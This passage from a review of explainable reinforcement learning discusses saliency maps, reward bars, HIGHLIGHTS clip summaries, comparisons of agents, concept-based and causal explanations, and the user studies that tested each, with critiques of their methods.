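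Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations in versions of Atari games that let them move objects and change the score. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball score quickly from behind them. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims for tunnels. If it does, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. The highlight did not follow the tunnel reliably, and its strength depended on where the tunnel was.

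In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own character. The researchers altered the score in four ways, such as resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, but the maps hardly changed. In the third test, enemies seemed to light up as they came near the player. The researchers found almost no relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, either in ordinary play or when they moved the enemies themselves.

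Atrey and colleagues attribute these failures to saliency methods changing pixels, whereas the claims are about concepts such as tunnels and enemies. Blurring a patch creates an image that the game would never produce, so the network's response may mean little. Even a meaningful response identifies only a region of the screen, and several concepts can share that region. They conclude that a saliency map is useful for exploration, because it can suggest a hypothesis, but that testing the hypothesis requires changing the game itself.

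The best defense of the maps is that they may have been accurate and people read too much into them. The Breakout agent might have learned to use a tunnel only where it usually digs one, in which case the highlight should have disappeared when the tunnel was elsewhere. In Amidar, the map marked the score as important, and changing the score did hurt the agent's performance. The map only failed to show how the agent used the score.

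The complaint about unnatural images also applies less to the maps in the strategy game, where turning an enemy fort into a friendly one produces a state that could plausibly occur. Atrey and colleagues accept that object-based methods may avoid the problem. Saliency maps can help people find faults in agents. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment by Greydanus and colleagues in which non-experts used the maps to spot agents that relied on hint pixels the researchers had added to the screen.

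This reply supports using the maps, but not as complete explanations. The Breakout map looks the same whether the agent aims at all tunnels or only at tunnels in one place, and researchers had to run an experiment to tell which. A developer who can run such an experiment can reasonably start with a map. A lay user usually cannot run one, and saliency maps have also scored poorly when researchers asked people to identify an agent's goal.

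### Reward bars on selected scenes

Reward bars explain one decision at a time, so an interface needs a way to choose which decisions to show. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses the HIGHLIGHTS method, which picks states in which the agent's action makes a large difference. Earlier work had added saliency maps to summaries of such states, but users found the maps hard to interpret correctly.

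Septon and colleagues expected bars to work better, partly because they are more faithful. The agent chooses by adding up the numbers in the bars, whereas a saliency map comes from probing the network after training. This argument is sound for explaining the agent's choice, but the bars can still be poor forecasts of future rewards, as the "paranoid" tank showed. Septon and colleagues also update the Q-value for each kind of reward separately. If each update assumes the next action that is best for that kind of reward, the bars will still add up to the total the agent uses, but they may overestimate future rewards.

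In two studies, participants had to work out the priorities of different agents, which drove on a motorway in one study and played Pacman in the other. Participants saw either states that HIGHLIGHTS picked or states that the agent often visited, with or without reward bars.

The motorway agents received different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. The "Fast and Furious" agent, for example, earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right.

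In Pacman, someone who read only the reward function would probably misjudge the agent's priorities. A normal pill was worth 1, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20, but the agent trained on these rewards focused on normal pills because the maze held so many of them. Reward bars can show this preference because they reflect all the reward the agent expects to collect, not just the reward for a single event.

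Reward bars helped people identify the agents' priorities more than the HIGHLIGHTS selection did, though HIGHLIGHTS also helped in Pacman. Combining the two helped further when an agent's preferences were close together.

However, the test suited the bars because participants had to identify which kind of reward mattered most to an agent, and the bars show expected reward by kind. The researchers had also used the agents' Q-values to help decide what the Pacman agents preferred, so the correct answers came partly from the same source as the bars. People with bars saw still images while the others saw short videos, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the bars. The studies support using bars to communicate an agent's priorities, but they don't show that bars help people predict what it will do next. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*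 (2023) later combined reward bars with views of what would have happened after a different action.

### Tools for exploring a whole policy

Developers and domain experts may want to look through thousands of states and runs. Visual analytics tools let them do this with linked charts, where selecting a state in one chart highlights it in the others. Deshpande and Schneider (2020) built an early prototype, *Vizarel*, that plotted states, action values and parts of the reward side by side, but they did not test it with users. Other early tools worked with only one type of agent. For example, DQNViz was built around Atari games, and DRLViz needed a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

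*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022) presents PolicyExplainer, a tool designed for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. It works with agents whether or not they learn a model of their environment, but people must be able to read the features that describe each state, so it does not work with agents that learn from pixels. The tool shows each available action as a tile coloured by its Q-value, and users click on tiles to ask why the agent took an action, why it did not take another, or when it takes a given action.

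PolicyExplainer's answers come from a surrogate model, a decision tree that imitates the agent's choices, rather than from the Q-values. The tree matched at least 99% of those choices, which was feasible because the largest of the three test worlds had only 10,368 states. In one of these worlds, a robot could carry two boxes but always delivered one before fetching the next. PolicyExplainer could show that the robot picks up a box only when it is empty-handed, but not why training had produced that behavior, because the tree contains only conditions and actions, not rewards.

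Ten computer science graduate students compared PolicyExplainer with an interface that gave its explanations as text. They rated the visual explanations significantly higher for understanding and trust, and said they took less effort. With the visual explanations, they needed an average of 40 seconds to understand why the agent chose an action, compared with 98 seconds with text. The text average excludes attempts that students abandoned. When they finished, they interpreted both kinds of explanation correctly. The text interface listed every condition that applied, so the problem may have been its length rather than the use of words. Three HIV researchers also tried PolicyExplainer on an agent that recommends drug treatments, and found it easy to understand.

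*VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) is for experts who train agents. It works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, even when the agent's only input is pixels. It places every state from many runs on a two-dimensional map, with similar states close together and lines tracing each run. One view emphasises the points where runs diverge, and another links states to the network's activations. A chart below the map shows rewards over time.

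Eight experts tested the tool on three Atari games, in two rounds with improvements in between. All eight found the critical events in Breakout, and six noticed that the agent narrowly missed balls it should have reached. Six also correctly suggested fixing this by having the agent always take its most probable action instead of picking at random in proportion to the probabilities. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface for oxygen, four of the five experts who did the task noticed when the agent had learned to refill. Only two worked out that it had to collect divers first.

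The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these discoveries the experts would have made from video and a reward chart alone. In the first round, the experts relied heavily on the reward chart and often found the map of states hard to interpret. Before they saw the tool, none regularly used saliency-style maps in their work, and some doubted that such maps were valid.

*VIME* (Das Antar, Molaei and colleagues, UIST 2024) covers a wider class of models. It handles any sequence model for which it can obtain the probability of each starting state and of each move from one state to the next. Its evaluation used two models that researchers had fitted to records of human behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, rather than agents that had learned a task by trial and error. One modelled drivers at intersections, and the other modelled people with multiple sclerosis.

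VIME draws sequences as bands that flow from one time step to the next, with wider bands for more common paths. Users filter and group the bands to build what-if scenarios, such as drivers who stop in the middle of an intersection. Das Antar and colleagues illustrate its use with a fault in the driving model, which gave a 2.9% chance that a car would slow from over 50 miles per hour to a stop within two seconds. The training data contained only 15 examples of drivers who stopped at that point.

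Fourteen graduate students with machine learning experience tried both VIME and an extended version of Google's What-If Tool. Twelve of them chose VIME when they could explore freely. VIME made groups of sequences easier to compare, but isolating a single sequence took repeated filtering. Das Antar and colleagues did not measure speed or count errors. VIME also does not display Q-values or expected rewards, so a user could discover that a model predicts an impossible stop but could not see the agent's expected reward for stopping.

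## Showing selected behaviour: clips, comparisons and lessons

Watching an agent act requires no new skill, unlike reading a chart of expected rewards. People routinely infer what others want from their actions, and the observers in the study by Hilpert and colleagues treated robots in much the same way. Some designers therefore leave out the numbers and focus on choosing which actions to show.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, argue for showing people a summary of an agent's behaviour rather than all of it. Much of what an agent does is dull, like a self-driving car sitting in traffic for an hour, and viewers who run out of time or patience may miss the moments that matter. Amir and Amir compare the summary to the highlight videos that sports scouts use, except that it should also include the agent's failures.

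### Scoring moments by what is at stake

HIGHLIGHTS looks for moments when a wrong move would be costly. It scores the importance of a state s by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values available there:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The maximum and minimum are both taken over the actions a. For a driver, a motorway exit is important because missing it means a long detour, while a choice between two equally quick streets is unimportant.

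Suppose the ball agent, with its discount of 0.9, passes a pit on its way to the far ball. Falling in gives a reward of −10 and ends the run. The agent can also wait for one step, which gives no reward.

| Where the agent is | Best action | Second-best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the pit, one step along | go on, 3.6 | wait, 3.24 | fall in, −10 | 13.6 |
| At the start | head for the far ball, 3.24 | wait, 2.92 | take the near ball, 2 | 1.24 |
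| Next to the far ball | take it, 4 | wait, 3.6 | step back, 3.24 | 0.76 |

A summary with room for one state would show the agent walking past the pit. Readers would learn more about the agent's preferences from its choice between the balls, because any competent agent avoids a pit, but that choice ranks second by a wide margin. Amir and Amir acknowledge a related weakness. When many actions are available, the worst is often one the agent would never consider, so the gap means little.

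Huber and colleagues later replaced the worst action in the formula with the second-best, as do Amitai and Amir (2021) in *I Don't Think So*. This change would not help here, because waiting always lowers this agent's expected return by a tenth. The new gaps are 0.36 beside the pit, 0.32 at the start and 0.4 next to the far ball. The formula now ranks the states by expected return, and the start, where the agent chooses between the balls, comes last.

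HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the agent plays:

1. Let the trained agent play 50 games, and calculate the importance of every state it reaches.
2. Until the summary holds five clips, add a clip for each new candidate state. After that, add one only if its state is more important than the least important state in the summary, and drop that state's clip.
3. Make each clip 40 steps long, ending 10 steps after the important state, so that viewers see what led up to it.
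4. After picking a state, ignore the next 50 steps, so that clips do not overlap.

The clip budget, here five, limits how much people have to watch. Amir and Amir used these numbers in their experiments, but a designer can change them.

If the ball agent passes the pit in every run, pit scenes could fill the whole summary. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, adds a diversity step to prevent this. It compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. New pit scenes then mainly replace other pit scenes, so a clip of the choice between the balls can stay in the summary.

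HIGHLIGHTS is still used as a baseline, for example in a user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025), a paper on written summaries.

### Choosing a Pacman player

Amir and Amir trained three Ms Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one agent to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. Some summaries came from HIGHLIGHTS, some showed random stretches of play, and some showed the first five stretches, as if the viewer had watched from the start until time ran out.

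The odds of a right choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading about the easiest pair, the agents with 200 and 2,000 games of training. Participants often called the better agent's play risky, and Amir and Amir suspect that this agent took more chances early in the game.

The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs, but for all three in a second experiment with 48 people. For the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, the diversity step multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about four. Participants often explained this choice by pointing to a clip in which a ghost ate the weaker agent. They were right, but it is a little worrying that one clip could influence them so much.

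People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they did much better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they do not know what it leaves out.

Using the agent's own Q-values to select important scenes can also hide its flaws. A badly trained agent has poor Q-values, which may not mark a dangerous moment as important, so the summary may omit a scene that would have exposed the problem. People significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the best agent. Amir and Amir suggest that this may be because the weaker agents had poorer Q-values or because they had fewer skills to show.

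### What else makes a moment worth showing

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) proposes several reasons to show a clip besides importance. Its method uses records of the agent's training and later play to find states that the agent visits very often or very rarely, and states where it nearly always takes the same action or keeps varying it. The method also finds low points, where every state that could come next is at least as good, and high points, where none is better. It then traces the most likely path from a low point to a high point, which shows the agent recovering from a bad situation.

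They tested these ideas on Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river by jumping on logs. They trained three agents:

- A well-tuned agent reached level 4.6 on average.
- A long-sighted agent noticed cars from far away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves. It reached level 2.0.
- A water-fearing agent lost 10,000 points in training whenever it died in the river, where the others lost 200. It never got across.

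Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Of the 11 kinds of summary, six showed a single kind of moment, three mixed opposites such as frequent and rare states, one included a clip of every kind, and one showed a single path out of a bad situation. Each participant saw six of the 11 kinds, with all three agents side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" so that people would take them for humans. Participants said where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

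No summary worked for every agent and every question. Sequeira and Gervasio measured the mismatch between people's answers and the agents' records on a scale from 0 to 1. When people judged where the long-sighted agent spent its time, the mismatch was 0.04 if they had seen moments of uncertainty and 0.70 if they had seen moments of confidence. People who saw only clips of low points underrated the well-tuned agent and thought that all three agents had similar problems.

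Mixing frequent and rare states gave good results overall. Showing a single path out of trouble conveyed the agents' relative abilities fairly well and left people the most confident. Including every kind of moment led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence. Half of those clips showed rare or uncertain situations, which may have made the agents look worse than they were.

All 11 summaries failed for the water-fearing agent. When participants were asked where it needed practice, the mismatch was never below 0.44. The scoring may explain some of this failure, because it counted the regions where an agent died as the ones where it needed practice. This agent never died in the river because it would not go in, so a participant who correctly answered that it needed practice there would have increased the mismatch.

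Huber and colleagues instead overlaid saliency maps on the clips in a summary, intending the clips to convey the overall policy and the maps to explain each decision. According to Septon and colleagues, the maps explained decisions poorly. The selection of clips worked better, and Amitai and Amir cite the study as evidence that HIGHLIGHTS beats random clips.

### Showing where two agents part ways

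Separate summaries of two agents can hide the difference between them, because two good agents will often agree on which moments are critical and do the same thing in them. For example, the ball agent has a short-sighted counterpart with a discount of 0.5 but a larger reward for the far ball. If each agent takes its best action, both head for the far ball when it is three steps away, but at five steps the counterpart takes the near ball instead. A clip of the five-step board would show the difference.

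Amitai and Amir's algorithm searches for such clips. One agent leads, and at every step the algorithm also checks which action the other agent would choose. When the two disagree, the second agent takes over for a few steps (five in Frogger, ten in a driving simulation). The algorithm records the states it reaches, then returns to the point of disagreement and lets the first agent continue. The agents then swap roles, since the leader determines which situations come up.

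This produces far too many disagreements to show, so the algorithm ranks them. It compares the last states that the two agents reach rather than only the moment of disagreement, because agents can disagree strongly about whether to overtake on the left or the right and still end up in the same place. It puts their Q-values on a common scale, adds both agents' valuations of each last state, and ranks the disagreement by the difference between the two totals. A disagreement ranks highly when both agents value one last state much more highly than the other.

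In the first of two studies, 74 people saw pairs of Frogger agents and picked the better one. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, and the other two averaged 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries did poorly. Several thought the best agent was indecisive, which Amitai and Amir attribute to one clip of the frog hopping back and forth between logs. People who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs, but were no more confident or satisfied.

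The second study gave 45 people both kinds of summary for agents that drove on a motorway, and asked which agent gave more priority to a given trait, such as keeping its distance. For one pair of agents, people answered significantly better with the disagreement summaries. Amitai and Amir attribute most of that gain to chance, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. In another comparison, the disagreement clips were the misleading ones. They showed an agent driving fast with an empty lane ahead, so it seemed to give distance no priority. With five clips per summary, it is hard to avoid unrepresentative selections like these.

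*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) builds on the same method. It collects the states where two agents disagree and the outcomes that follow, and uses them to work out how the agents' preferences differ.

### Did the update help?

A comparison may show the same agent before and after someone has corrected it. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested whether people could tell if their own feedback had improved an agent. They recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280.

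The agent moved around a grid, where it earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants first played three games themselves. Then, in each of five rounds, they watched the agent on one board and marked the moves they would have made differently. The researchers had trained six policies beforehand, and the system swapped in whichever nearby policy agreed with most of the participant's corrections so far, so the agent did not learn from the corrections themselves. This made the study practical to run, but it also meant that an update could easily make the agent play worse.

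The researchers divided participants into four groups, which differed in how they learned of the update:

- The control group (69 people) read a notice that the agent had changed, and the system adopted every update.
- The same-board group (62) watched the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given feedback.
- The random-board group (76) watched both policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
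- The salient-contrast group (73) watched both on the board where their scores differed most.

After each round, the last three groups decided whether to keep the update, which the researchers had told them might be harmful. A decision could be counted as right if it chose the policy that scored higher on the feedback board, or if it chose the one that scored higher on average across all 18 boards. These two standards often gave different results. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the feedback board but only 65% improved it on average, so at least 9% of updates helped on that board without helping overall.

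When decisions were judged by the average, the salient-contrast group made the most correct ones, significantly more than any other group. The difference was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, salient-contrast viewers were correct 72.7% of the time, against 42.0% for same-board viewers, who did worse than chance. Same-board viewers were more accurate about the feedback board. When an update had helped there, they recognised it 89.8% of the time, against 77.7% for salient-contrast viewers. Many same-board viewers who kept a harmful update may have judged what they saw correctly and been wrong only in assuming that it held elsewhere.

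Satisfaction barely reflected these results. Average ratings were 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for salient contrast and 4.61 for a random board, and did not differ significantly. People in the same-board group were significantly more likely to say the display had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. They were probably right, but seeing the change did not help them reject a bad update.

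After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a final game for a bonus. The salient-contrast group ended up with the best agents, which averaged 9.77 points against 8.11 in the control group. This group also let the agent play most often, although the difference was significant only compared with the random-board group. It was the only group in which people who trusted the agent had better agents than people who did not.

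The published test statistics are too large to come from comparing one score per person, so the tests must have counted each decision separately. Each participant made up to five decisions, so the p-values are probably too small, though a gap of 30 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

A more serious limit is that the system needed the true scoring rule to find the board with the greatest contrast. It could have used that rule to calculate which policy was better and shown the user the result. The method would be most useful when only the user knows what counts as good, but a designer would then need another way to find informative boards, such as looking for places where the two policies act differently. The board with the greatest contrast can also be unrepresentative, so an update that does slightly worse on 17 boards and much better on one would look like an improvement.

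### From clips to lessons

A summary leaves viewers to interpret its clips on their own, whereas a lesson adds an order, tests and feedback. Machine teaching methods select demonstrations based on what a learner could deduce from them, assuming that people infer rewards from behaviour as an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm does.

The calculation treats a robot's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as steps taken and squares of mud crossed. A demonstration is informative because it rules out weights under which the robot would have taken another path:

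w · (μ_shown − μ_other) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, and each μ lists how much of each feature a path contains, with later steps discounted. Suppose a taxi robot takes eight steps around a square of mud instead of six steps through it. If each step has a penalty of 1 and we ignore discounting, the formula implies that the penalty for the mud is at least 2. Another demonstration, in which the robot drives through the mud to save four steps, would show that the penalty is at most 4. A teacher can order such demonstrations by difficulty and choose ones that correct a likely mistake.

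Earlier work had found that people had limited success learning complicated policies from examples, possibly because they saw only correct behaviour. In her thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan tried an idea from mathematics classrooms, where pupils who explain and correct a wrong answer tend to remember the method better.

Narayan taught 39 people online about two robots, the taxi and one that could save energy by riding a skateboard. Coloured shapes stood in for things like mud, so people could not rely on what they already knew. Everyone saw the same demonstrations and took practice tests on the same boards. In the practice tests, a control group predicted the robot's path, and a second group also explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it and corrected it. Narayan took the wrong paths from the most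 common mistakes in an earlier study. Everyone took a final test immediately afterwards, and 30 people returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second one.

The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly on either final test, in how much they felt they had learned, or in how taxing they found the task. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests while the control group got worse, but this trend was not significant, and five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group did not take the second test. The thesis nevertheless presents the trend as a sign of better retention. Narayan estimates that a proper experiment would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

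Two coders sorted 363 written explanations by the kind of reasoning they contained. Of the 25 people who had to give explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, for example by arguing that a detour to a recharging station would use more energy than it gained. Only two mainly copied what they had seen. The people who reasoned about rewards also predicted the robots' behaviour better than most of the others. These results support the premise that people infer aims from actions, at least in small worlds with a few visible features. They are weaker evidence that such reasoning causes better predictions, because the other groups were tiny and people who are good at the task may simply reason this way.

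### Condensing whole runs

Clips leave out most of a run, but some interfaces show the whole run in less detail. *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) describes one meant to help people without training in reinforcement learning see how agents differ. A neural network compresses each game screen into a short list of numbers, so that similar screens get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then groups screens that are close in both appearance and time. The network turns the middle of each group back into a picture, and the interface links the pictures in order. Users can follow them along a slider or on a map that places similar pictures close together.

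Nine people with a background in computer science tried the interface on five Atari games. They watched an animation of one agent and had to find the matching run among six, using either the condensed runs or full animations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, which Takagi and colleagues take as a sign that the condensed version keeps what matters. Nine people are far too few to establish that, and people can match recordings without understanding why an agent behaves as it does. Most participants found the slider useful because they could step through a run without waiting for it to replay, but about half saw little use for the map, and some found it cluttered.

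Condensing seems more valuable with several agents, because a viewer cannot easily follow them all at once. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) uses a Hasse diagram, which shows which tasks must come before others, to summarise teams in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. The algorithm goes through each agent's completed tasks in order. It adds a node for each new task, or adds the agent's name to the existing node if the task is already there, and draws an arrow from the agent's previous task. Finally, it removes any arrow that the remaining ones already imply.

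Suppose robot 1 clears a door and robot 2 puts out a fire, and then they lift a beam together. The diagram has arrows from the door and the fire to the beam, which is labelled with both robots' names. No arrow joins the door and the fire because the record doesn't establish which came first.

Twenty people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and which tasks had to come first. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with a separate flowchart for each agent. Of seven quality ratings, only completeness differed significantly. Participants saw a table of which agent did what and a list of rules about order, both derived from the diagrams, rather than the diagrams themselves, so the format may account for some of the gain.

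Each diagram covers one run, and the interface showed the three most frequent plans from 100 runs. Choosing plans by frequency works only if plans recur. In the largest search-and-rescue test, with nine agents and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so three diagrams would represent 3% of the runs. Boggess and colleagues note, however, that the diagrams fell into a few broad types.

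The system can use the same diagrams to answer questions. If a user asks when certain robots do a task, it looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates the moments when they do it from all others. It lists a condition as one that "must" hold if the diagrams fix its place in the order, and otherwise as one that "may" be needed. It can also explain why robots do not do a task in a given situation, and what they do after a task.

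In a second study, 21 people used these answers to predict what a team would do. They did significantly better than with older answers that combined a separate explanation for each agent. The differences were very large, between 2.2 and 3 standard deviations for all three kinds of question, and people rated the new answers higher on all seven measures. However, the older answers were fairly easy to beat, because they left out every task whose order was uncertain and the test asked people to predict which tasks would happen.

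### Clips and ordinary behaviour

Any method that selects striking moments can mislead viewers about the rest of an agent's behaviour. Suppose a self-driving car completes 50 simulated trips, five of which include a near miss. HIGHLIGHTS could fill its five clips with the near misses, although 90% of the trips were uneventful. A viewer might well conclude that the car is reckless, or that it is brilliant at avoiding crashes, but would learn little about how it drives on an average trip.

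The experiments show that this worry is justified. One clip of a hesitant frog made the best Frogger agent look indecisive, and clips of low points made a good player look weak. Sequeira and Gervasio point out that viewers extrapolate from the clips and may judge them against their own idea of how a normal player behaves.

Random clips represent ordinary behaviour more fairly, but people who watched them were worse at choosing a Pacman player than people who watched selected clips. Good and bad agents can look much the same in ordinary play. This suggests that designers should start from the decision the viewer has to make. Someone choosing between two agents needs to see where they differ, but someone who will work beside one agent every day probably needs to see how it behaves in routine situations as well as emergencies.

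Designers could also tell viewers how the clips were chosen. Amir and Amir recommend conveying how often each situation occurs, and Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding short captions and figures on overall performance. In the driving example, a caption saying that near misses occurred on five of 50 trips would correct the worst misunderstanding and take almost no effort to add. Both pairs of researchers hid the score in their experiments to make sure people judged the behaviour, so their results may understate how well people would do with both clips and a few basic facts.

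Captions don't help when an agent's task isn't visual. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that summaries suit visual tasks but not agents that work with other kinds of input, such as personal assistants. A short clip of Pacman shows where the ghosts are and which way the player turns, but a clip of an assistant at work may show only text whose significance depends on an earlier request.

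## Describing the agent in human terms: concepts, causes and rules

People who watch clips of an agent describe what they see in their own words, and their descriptions can be wrong. An interface can instead describe the agent through familiar concepts, causes and rules. The argument for this is that people already think in those terms.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) draws on psychological research suggesting that people explain events by their causes and use the same causal knowledge to imagine how things could have gone differently. Similarly, *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) does not treat "higher Q-value" as a concept in chess, because an expert would describe the same move as capturing a queen.

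### From states to named concepts

Das and colleagues set three conditions for a concept. It must come from human knowledge of the task, bear on the goal, and apply to many situations. In chess, "king safety" meets all three, but "knight on A4" does not, because it has no stated connection to winning. Their system works as follows:

1. Experts list the concepts. Connect 4, where players drop tokens into columns and try to line up four, has five concepts, including blocking an opponent's win and controlling the centre. Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, has eight, including slowing down and reducing tilt.
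2. Handwritten rules determine which concepts apply to each move of a skilled agent, and a template turns them into a sentence. For example, the agent plays column 4 because this controls the centre and makes three in a row.
3. Two neural networks convert moves and sentences into lists of numbers. Training brings each move close to its correct sentence and keeps it away from wrong ones.
4. For a new move, the system retrieves the sentence whose numbers are closest.

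Training minimises the average of (d − y)², where d is the distance between a move and a sentence, and y is 0 for a correct pair and 1 for a wrong one. At a distance of 0.2, the error is 0.04 for a correct pair and 0.64 for a wrong one. The trained system retrieved the wrong sentence about 14% of the time in Connect 4 and almost never in Lunar Lander.

Lunar Lander needed further work because the agent acts many times a second and nearly every action slows the craft. Das and colleagues added a filter that drops concepts not immediately relevant to success. They also grouped repeated actions, so four sentences about tilt became one about alternating the side engines for four steps.

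They tested the explanations on 75 people in Connect 4 and 105 in Lunar Lander. Participants played three scored games, spent a session with a skilled agent, and played three more. In Connect 4, people who saw the system's concepts improved significantly more than people who saw no explanation, only the agent's move, or the values of all available moves. They improved about as much as people whose explanations came directly from the experts' rules, so the occasional wrong sentence seems to have done little harm. In Lunar Lander, the full list of concepts did not help. People who saw concepts that were both filtered and grouped did significantly better than those who saw the full list, the values, only the actions, or no explanation.

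These results show that concepts can teach people to play, but not that people understood the agent, because nobody had to predict what it would do. The scoring also favoured players who had seen the concepts, because Das and colleagues scored players with the reward functions they had used to train agents. In Connect 4, these functions gave points for the listed concepts, and in Lunar Lander, the concepts had come from the reward function. A player who had just read about controlling the centre could gain points by controlling it, whether or not this led to more wins.

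The explanations also do not depend on how the agent chose its move. The system takes in the position before and after the move, so a beginner who played the same column would get the same sentence. The explanations are more closely tied to the agent when the system also helps to train it by triggering a small extra reward whenever a concept applies, because the concepts are then part of what the agent learns to pursue. Das and colleagues found that this extra reward saved about 200,000 training samples in Connect 4.

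### Causal graphs

A list of a move's merits does not explain how the move leads to the goal. Madumal and colleagues show this with an action influence model, a graph of causes and effects whose arrows are labelled with the agent's actions. Their main example is a reduced version of StarCraft II with four actions: building a supply depot, building barracks, training soldiers and attacking. The graph has nine variables, including the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and soldiers, and the enemy units and buildings destroyed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early survey, lists all nine.

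1. A person draws the graph. For example, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers, but only when the agent trains soldiers.
2. During the agent's training, a regression learns the size of each influence. A step in which the agent builds a depot updates only the equation for building depots.
3. To explain why the agent took an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the variables that bring reward. It reports the beginning and end of this chain and leaves out the middle, so that a long chain does not overwhelm the user.
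4. To explain why the agent did not take another action, the program also follows that action's chain, simulates its results, and reports where the two differ.

In one example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, but three would be better according to the simulation. The program replies that a depot is more desirable because it increases the number of depots, and that the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. This explanation is thin because it doesn't mention that depots allow more soldiers. Users could see that link only in a picture of the chain beside the text.

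Madumal and colleagues tested the model on 120 people in four equal groups. After watching five clips and asking questions about them, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
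| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal graph did significantly better than the list of variables and no explanation, but the detailed one did not. About 68% of answers were correct with the simpler graph, compared with 53% with no explanation. People also rated the simpler graph's explanations as more complete and satisfying than the lists of variables, but not as significantly better for understanding. None of the explanations significantly affected trust.

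A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), casts some doubt on this advantage. Its 90 participants each saw three scenarios, with a different type of explanation for each. The earlier causal explanations did better than giving no explanation in only one scenario, the original StarCraft II task, and only on one of two statistical tests.

The follow-up also points out that the earlier model's equations describe how actions change the game, so they explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. The model would give the same sensible explanations for an agent that built depots at random. The new version therefore adds a small decision tree trained to imitate the agent, and keeps only the conditions from the tree that also lie on the causal chain.

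The new version's explanations also include a later action that the current one makes possible, such as building barracks in order to train soldiers. A neural network predicts this later action. The idea came from 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about the agent's behaviour, which often mentioned such later actions.

With both additions, the explanations worked better than giving no explanation in all three scenarios. They were significantly better than the earlier causal explanations in only one scenario, where participants had to choose their own next action to help the agent. Participants chose correctly 81% of the time, against 50% with the earlier version. This makes sense because a teammate needs to know what the agent is preparing to do.

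Both versions rely on a person to draw the graph. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) instead describes a way to learn it from records of the agent's experience. A learned graph can miss causes that the agent did not explore enough. In one StarCraft II task, the graph had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, because the agent had rarely tried building more workers and the records contained too little evidence of the effect.

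### CausalXRL

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) also learns the graph from data, but for games in which an agent controls many units at once. A change in the enemy's army may result from dozens of simultaneous actions, so each arrow connects two quantities rather than being attached to an action. The main test is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which blue and red sides gather resources, build barracks and produce light, heavy and ranged units.

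1. Experts choose the variables, here the number of units of each type on each side.
2. The researchers replay a trained agent's games and record the numbers each time they change.
3. For each pair of variables, such as blue ranged units and red heavy units, they fit a model that predicts the next change in one from the current value of the other and of all remaining variables. The model adds together many small decision trees.
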